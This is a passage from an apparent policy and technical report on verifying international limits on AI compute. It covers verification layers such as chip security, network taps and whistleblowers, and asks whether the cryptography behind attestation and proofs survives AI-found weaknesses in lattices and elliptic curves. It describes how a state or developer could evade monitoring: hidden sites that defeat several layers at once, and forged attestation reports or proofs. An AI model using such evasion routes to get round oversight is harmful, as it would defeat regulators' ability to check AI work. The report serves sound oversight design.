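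Large AI projects also involve many people. Published contributor lists include 287 people for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini, not counting most of the people who build or supply data centers. Baker and colleagues propose that developers regularly send relevant employees to a building secured by the verifier. Every visit would last the same amount of time, so the developer couldn't tell who had reported something. A government could still limit a secret project to a small, loyal group, and it will need fewer people as AI systems take over more of the engineering.

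### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues combine these methods into six layers. In principle, each layer could verify an entire agreement by itself, so the others serve as backup.

| Layer | Hidden work at known sites | Unknown sites | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | Signed records of all work | Chips that stop working without approval | Today's features are probably breakable |
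| Network taps | Traffic compared with declarations | Tracking of chips from factory to disposal | Analysis unsolved; the strongest taps need redesigned hardware |
| Power and other sensors | Compute accounting | Sealed servers that refuse forbidden work | Needs research and mass installation |
| Whistleblower programs | Reports from staff | Reports from staff, builders and suppliers | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
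| Interviews | Inconsistent answers | Inconsistent answers | Could start soon; reliability unclear |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepted messages, hacking | The same | Already exists; reliability unclear |

The technical layers are less independent for unknown sites than they appear in the table. Chips or servers that block forbidden work help only if every new one has this feature, so the verifier first has to find all the factories and any older clusters. Baker and colleagues expect this search to rely mainly on non-technical methods and satellite images. A state that hid a factory from foreign intelligence could therefore defeat several layers at once.

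*Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report led by researchers at Oxford, proposes a neutral data center that rival states would build, secure and inspect together. Chips or network equipment in each state's own data centers would produce commitments to all the code and data they handled. The state would later bring the code and data to the neutral site, which would check them against the commitments and run the other side's secret tests. Only the results would leave the site. These checks could show that the recorded work followed the rules, but a hidden data center would produce no commitments. For undeclared sites, the report relies on each state's own intelligence, satellite images and monitoring of infrastructure.

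Like Baker and colleagues, the Oxford report prefers separate devices to new security features in AI chips. Miles Brundage is an author of both reports, so their agreement is not fully independent. The reports differ more on existing chips, whose security features Baker and colleagues distrust. The Oxford report bases one of its two designs on those features and says it might be rolled out quickly, but calls for research into how well the features resist sophisticated attacks.

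They also disagree about how much to rely on people. Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers and interviews as full layers of verification, though with uncertain reliability. The Oxford report considers these methods less suitable as an agreement's main support and suggests using them alongside others. The Oxford view seems safer for an agreement between rival states, since a government can intimidate its own citizens. But people are also among the few sources of evidence about unknown sites.

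Their estimates of scale and time also differ. Baker and colleagues consider only work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months. The Oxford report assumes that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centers, so the verifier would have to check small sites too. It classifies rules on computing in data centers as unverifiable today but verifiable after five years of serious effort, and suggests that separate verification devices might take as little as several months to design, build and deploy. Baker and colleagues give no date, but expect that states can get around the technical layers until research advances substantially.

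Question 5 has the least complete answer of the five. At a known site, a verifier with meters, an accurate chip count and the ability to re-run declared work could put an upper limit on how much computing a developer might be hiding. That limit would still be several percent of the site's capacity if the estimate of training efficiency is as uncertain as in the example above. For unknown sites, a complete chip register would allow a similar calculation, but no such register exists. Until one does, a state looking for a rival's secret data center has to rely mainly on its intelligence agencies and on people willing to disclose it.

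## Whether the cryptography will hold against AI

Most of the evidence described so far, from Merkle roots to attestation reports, is reliable only if nobody can solve certain mathematical problems. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard because people have tried to solve them for decades and failed. In the second half of 2026, AI systems made progress on several of them. Some of the results are unpublished and held by companies that an overseer would want to check.

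### What each tool relies on

| Tool | What has to stay hard | What a break would allow |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling, Freivalds' check, the sumcheck | Nothing, once the prover has committed to its data | – |
| Hash commitments and Merkle roots | Finding two inputs with the same hash | Changing a record after publishing its hash |
| Hash-based zero-knowledge proofs | Finding two inputs with the same hash; sometimes extra conjectures | Proofs of false claims |
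| Compact proofs that use pairings | Recovering secret numbers from points on special elliptic curves | Proofs of false claims |
| Most signatures on attestation reports | Recovering private keys from points on ordinary elliptic curves | Reports from chips that don't exist |
| Newer signatures, such as ML-DSA | Problems about structured lattices | Forged signatures |
| Encrypted connections to an enclave | Problems about elliptic curves, lattices or both | Reading weights and test questions from recorded traffic |

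An elliptic curve, as cryptographers use it, is a set of points with a rule for adding them. A computer can add a point to itself *k* times in a few hundred steps, even if *k* has 77 digits, because it can keep doubling. Nobody has published a practical way to recover *k* from the result, so *k* can serve as a private key and the resulting point as the public key. The standard curves P-256 and P-384 are named for the size of the numbers they use, 256 and 384 bits. Some curves also allow an operation called a pairing, which lets a verifier check that hidden numbers were multiplied correctly. Pairings can shrink a proof to a few hundred bytes.

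A lattice is a regular grid of points, and the lattices used in cryptography have hundreds of dimensions. Finding the grid point nearest to a given location is easy with the right description of the grid and, as far as anyone knows, infeasible without it. Structured lattices repeat a pattern, which makes keys smaller but may give an attacker something to exploit. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, would break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so standards bodies are moving to lattices. Algorithms meant to resist such a computer are called post-quantum.

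### A faster method for 3-SAT

In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding yes-or-no values for *n* variables that satisfy a list of conditions, each involving at most three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2ⁿ attempts. Under the hypothesis, the exponent would grow in proportion to *n* for any method, but in the new algorithms it grows more slowly. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation*.

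An attacker trying to defeat a Merkle root could write "find an input with this SHA-256 hash" as a 3-SAT problem. Translating the hash function directly, gate by gate, gives roughly 100,000 variables. If the new method took 2^(*n*/log₂ *n*) steps for *n* variables, it would need about 2⁶⁰⁰⁰ steps for this problem. That is far fewer than 2ⁿ, but far more than the roughly 2²⁵⁶ attempts needed to guess an input with the given hash, or the roughly 2¹²⁸ needed to find any two inputs with the same hash.

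A result about how running time grows implies little about a problem of one fixed size, such as breaking SHA-256. That would take a method that exploits the function's own design, and nobody has announced one. But the refutation shows that a widely held belief about hardness can be wrong. It has also led to new attacks on structured lattices, though the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 experts, describes these attacks as only slightly faster than exponential.

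### The lattice results

On November 30, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm for some of the structured-lattice problems behind two post-quantum standards, ML-KEM for key exchange and ML-DSA for signatures. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) gives the running time as *n*^O(log *n*), where *n* is the size of each structured component and the number of components is fixed.

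The O in the formula hides a constant that multiplies the exponent. Both standards use *n* = 256, and log₂ 256 is 8, so a constant of 1 would give 256⁸, or 2⁶⁴, steps, which is within reach of large computers. But CIRG estimates that an attack on the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, so the constant must be above 15. Older attacks take much less computation, and even those are far out of reach.

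The result matters more for the future. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon but doesn't know whether they will make the standards easier to break. According to Newsroom America's *Anthropic Reports Advance in Lattice Cryptography, Says Current Security Systems Unaffected* (2026), Anthropic still considers both standards among the strongest available but has less long-term confidence in structured lattices. NIST (2026), the US standards institute, has assessed the findings and remains confident in its standards.

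In *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, Ryan (2026) advises anyone already using the standards to do nothing for now, because a mistake made while rushing to change keys is a greater risk than the attack. CIRG recommends that anyone adopting the standards choose the highest security level their application can support. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher levels by adding components, which also increases the computation the new attack requires.

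Anthropic's tests also offer some reassurance, because the company reported no better attack using ordinary computers on mainstream lattice systems, and no better quantum attack on unstructured lattices. In *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, Valsorda (2026) takes some comfort that AI companies are studying ML-KEM and ML-DSA and that the reported attack was the best they found.

HAWK, a newer signature scheme, did worse. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used Claude in July to weaken it while it was under consideration as a post-quantum standard. The attack runs in a few hours against a weaker version of the scheme, according to *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026). No production system used HAWK. Such failures were common before AI was used to find them. NIST's Dustin Moody told Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more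 ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, that every round of the agency's evaluations had eliminated at least one algorithm.

### Unpublished weaknesses in current cryptography

The findings most relevant to today's enclaves are secret. On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their tests of unreleased models had turned up flaws in some cryptographic methods now used online. Each company made its discovery independently. The flaws are mathematical, so fixing a program won't remove them. The companies say their findings don't affect NIST's post-quantum standards and are no immediate threat to the public. They named no algorithms, and a day later Johnson (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that neither the companies nor the government had said which standards are involved, or whether the findings weaken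 them or break them completely, so the effect on attestation is unknown.

Outsiders have tried to infer the answer from government advice. On December 2, the US National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of sensitive government systems to move faster to post-quantum algorithms and to look for older algorithms, including pairing-based cryptography and elliptic curves other than P-384 and P-521. Valsorda concludes that 256-bit curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Most pairing-based systems also use groups of about that size.

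Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure, because the NSA's earlier guidance already specified P-384 and RSA with at least 3,072 bits, so the advisory might have listed them even without a new attack. But Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that the NSA still tolerates 2,048-bit RSA in some old systems and makes no such exception for P-256, although standard estimates rate P-256 as strong as 3,072-bit RSA. Google has also announced that from March 15, 2027, Chrome will no longer accept P-256 keys from the organizations that vouch for websites. Google gave no reason, but the decision makes Valsorda's reading more likely. SMBlog infers from the NSA's continued acceptance of RSA that AI systems have made no progress on factoring.

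If Valsorda is right, attestation reports from Intel's server enclaves would be in doubt, because they are signed with P-256. AMD's and NVIDIA's reports use P-384 and would probably still hold. An enclave that combines an Intel processor with an NVIDIA GPU, as in the Gemini safety test, would produce one report of each kind. Compact pairing-based proofs would also be in doubt. Many of these proof systems depend on public curve points derived from a secret number, which the people who set up the system are supposed to destroy. Anyone who recovered the number from those points could forge a proof of any false statement.

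The cost of an attack is unknown. US agencies said in a joint statement that the discoveries pose no "immediate and widespread threat" (quoted in Matishak and Martin, 2026). Valsorda suggests this could mean that an attack is barely practical and that few organizations could afford it. That would reassure most internet users, but not a verifier whose prover is a state or a leading AI company, since the prover might be one of those few.

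Anthropic and OpenAI also have a conflict of interest, because they know about weaknesses that their potential overseers may not, and either company could be the prover in a future check. Nothing suggests that they would use this knowledge to forge evidence, and they say they have restricted access to it. Still, a regulator shouldn't accept evidence whose security depends on a problem that the prover may secretly know how to solve. Until the regulator learns which algorithms are weak, it can ask for hash-based proofs and post-quantum signatures.

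### Weaknesses closer to the proof systems

A proof system can weaken even if its hash function remains secure. In many hash-based proofs, the prover expands its data into a longer, redundant table and commits to it with a Merkle root. The redundancy spreads any false claim over many entries, so the verifier can catch it by opening a few at random. The number of openings needed depends on how much a false table must differ from every valid one.

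Suppose the table is twice as long as the data. Proven results let designers assume that each opening misses a false claim with probability about 0.71, the square root of 1/2, so they need 200 openings to reduce the chance of a successful cheat to 2⁻¹⁰⁰. To save space, some designers relied on a conjecture that the probability is only about 0.5, which would make 100 openings enough.

In late 2025, researchers refuted the strongest versions of this conjecture. This removed the justification for the smaller number, though it didn't show how to forge proofs in working systems. A designer can return to the proven figure, which makes proofs up to twice as large but adds little to proving time because openings are a small part of the prover's work. A regulator should therefore ask whether a stated error probability is based on a theorem or a conjecture.

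Also in 2025, researchers showed that replacing a verifier's random choices with a hash can let some proof systems accept false claims about specially constructed programs.

### Forged evidence and exposed secrets

A break in cryptography can let a cheater forge new evidence, or it can reveal old secrets. Forgery is a danger only from the time of the break. If an attacker learns to recover signing keys in 2029, a verifier can stop accepting those signatures then. Upgrading doesn't protect secrets that have already been sent because, as Hurst points out, anyone who recorded the earlier traffic will still have it. US officials have warned for years that foreign intelligence agencies are storing encrypted data to read later.

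In the enclave design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the key that decrypts the model's weights is sent to the enclave encrypted with the enclave's public key. If that public key relies on an elliptic curve, somebody who recorded the exchange and obtained the encrypted weights could recover the key and read the weights if the curve is later broken. Weights lose much of their commercial value within a few years as better models appear, but secret test questions about weapons could stay dangerous for decades. Developers should therefore switch these exchanges to ML-KEM, preferably combined with an older method, before they replace their signatures.

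In the original form of proof-of-learning, the prover publishes its whole training record in encrypted form. If the encryption fails later, anyone can read the weights and training data. Publishing only a Merkle root and keeping the record private would avoid this risk.

Zero-knowledge proofs often keep their private inputs secret even if the proof system later stops being sound. Some widely used pairing-based systems hide these inputs perfectly, so no amount of computing power can extract them from the proof. If such a system were broken, a prover could forge new proofs, but the old ones still wouldn't reveal the model's weights.

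### Evidence that survives a break

Suppose a developer signs the Merkle root of a training transcript in December 2026, and in 2029 an attacker learns to recover the private key. The attacker can then sign a different root and date it December 2026. A judge who sees only the two signatures can't tell which is genuine.

A time-stamp solves this. In December 2026, the regulator enters the developer's root and signature in a public log. Each day's entry includes a hash of the previous day's, and several independent organizations keep copies. Nobody can insert a 2029 forgery into the 2026 part of the log without changing every later hash and every copy. The old signature is still good evidence because it existed when nobody could have forged it. The same is true of a time-stamped zero-knowledge proof or attestation report.

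This argument depends on knowing when forgery became possible, which may happen well before the public hears of it. Anthropic and OpenAI say only that they found the weaknesses "in recent months" and are withholding the exact dates. A cautious verifier would therefore ask for more support for any 2026 evidence that relies on a suspect curve.

The log itself depends on a hash function, but some attacks on that function would leave older entries secure. In 2004, researchers showed how to create two files with the same hash under MD5, an older function. A dishonest prover could use this method to prepare two versions of a record, publish the shared hash and choose later which version to reveal. But nobody has published a practical way to find a second file that matches the MD5 hash of an existing one, so a commitment made before 2004 is still hard to change. If SHA-256 began to weaken in the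 same way, developers could hash their original records again with a stronger function and log the new roots. To do this, they would have to keep the records, which can fill petabytes for a large training run.

Recomputation depends least on old cryptography. If the complete transcript survives and its root is in the log, a verifier can repeat the sampled steps in 2035 and reach their own conclusion without trusting any signature from 2026.

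### What the remedies cost

The simplest remedy is a larger key or hash. Replacing SHA-256 with a 512-bit hash doubles the Merkle proof for one item in a million from 640 to 1,280 bytes. Signatures grow more when the verifier also switches to a different hard problem.

| Signature | Relies on | Size |
|---|---|---|
| P-256 | Elliptic curves | 64 bytes |
| P-384 | Elliptic curves | 96 bytes |
| RSA, 3,072 bits | Factoring | 384 bytes |
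| ML-DSA, highest level | Structured lattices | 4,627 bytes |
| SLH-DSA, smallest version | Hash functions | 7,856 bytes |

These sizes matter for signed inference traffic, but not for a training run that needs one signature on a Merkle root. Signing each token separately with ML-DSA would add more than four kilobytes for every few characters of text. The provider can instead sign one Merkle root that covers many tokens.

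A verifier can also require two valid signatures based on different mathematical problems. ML-DSA and SLH-DSA signatures together take about 12.5 kilobytes, and a forger would have to solve a structured-lattice problem and break a hash function. Signatures on two elliptic curves would give much less protection, because one mathematical advance could break both. Duplicating a zero-knowledge proof takes far more computation than adding a signature, because generating one proof takes many times as much computation as producing the answer itself. Verifiers might therefore require duplicate proofs only for a few critical claims.

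Hash functions are a useful fallback because many of these tools need nothing else. Willison (2026) quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thinks AI is getting good at attacking cryptography at an ideal time, because the world is already replacing its public-key algorithms. Green makes an exception for the possibility that we live in what theorists call Minicrypt, a world where hash functions can be secure but public-key encryption is impossible. An overseer in that world would still have Merkle roots, hash-based proofs and hash-based signatures. Developers would lose the usual way of sending secret weights to an enclave and would have to deliver encryption keys in person.

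Replacing an algorithm quickly requires preparation. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the NSA wants systems in which operators can swap algorithms easily. Operators also have to retire the old key. Hurst warns that software that trusts both an old key and its replacement is still open to forgeries made with the old one. An AI regulator would therefore need the power to retire a key on a fixed date, even if some provers aren't ready.

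Official timetables still allow years for the move to post-quantum cryptography. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026) set out NIST's plan in October. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) gives the main dates as 2030 for federal key exchange and 2031 for federal signatures, with the old public-key algorithms disallowed after 2035. NIST now plans a faster schedule. Anthropic and OpenAI intend to move their systems in the first half of 2027.

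Machine-checked proofs address a different risk, which is that AI systems that can find flaws in mathematics can also find bugs in a verifier, the program that checks a proof. FlashProve's developers used the Lean language to rule out such bugs in one of its verifiers. But a theorem about a verifier normally assumes that the hash function is secure, so it gives no protection if the hash fails. *some notes about anthropics new results* adds that such proofs depend heavily on how people state the theorem, which experts still have to check. For example, a theorem might guarantee that some set of weights produced an answer without requiring that those weights match the published commitment, in which case a provider could use any model it liked even though the proof was correct.

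### Keys fixed in chips

A verifier can update its software in days, but a key or algorithm built into a chip may last as long as the chip. Garrett describes this problem in TPMs, small security chips that store a computer's keys. Most TPMs more than a couple of years old support only 2,048-bit RSA and P-256. Their owners could switch from P-256 to RSA, but RSA signs much more slowly.

A weakened key in hardware may still be better than a strong key on an ordinary disk. Garrett estimates that physically extracting a key from a TPM costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars. If breaking P-256 costs millions, a thief would choose the physical attack, and the new weakness would change little. Nobody outside a small group knows how much breaking P-256 costs, so owners can't yet make this comparison.

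For attestation, the manufacturer's keys matter more than any single chip's, because somebody who recovers the key that certifies chips can invent as many chips as they like instead of imitating just one. Chrome's plan follows similar reasoning. It rejects P-256 keys belonging to the organizations that certify websites but, according to Garrett, still accepts them from individual sites.

Some chips can get new attestation keys through a firmware update. This works only if the chip can distinguish a genuine update from a forged one, and the algorithm for that check may itself be permanent. Hurst advises buyers to ask vendors how to change it, because doing so may require replacing the circuit board. Before the cryptography is broken, a chip can use its old key to authenticate its new one over the network. Afterwards, a forger could authenticate a fake key the same way, so inspectors would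 have to visit each machine to register its new key.

AI chips become obsolete faster than most hardware, so their signatures don't need to stay secure for as long. Petrie and Aarne estimate that chips take 2.7 to 3.9 years to become too weak for frontier work, which suggests that a chip sold today needs a signature algorithm that will last until about 2030. Purpose-built verification processors may stay in service longer, but most have not been built yet, so their makers can still choose safer algorithms. Hash-based signatures would suit firmware updates, which are rare enough that an extra eight kilobytes and slow signing hardly matter.
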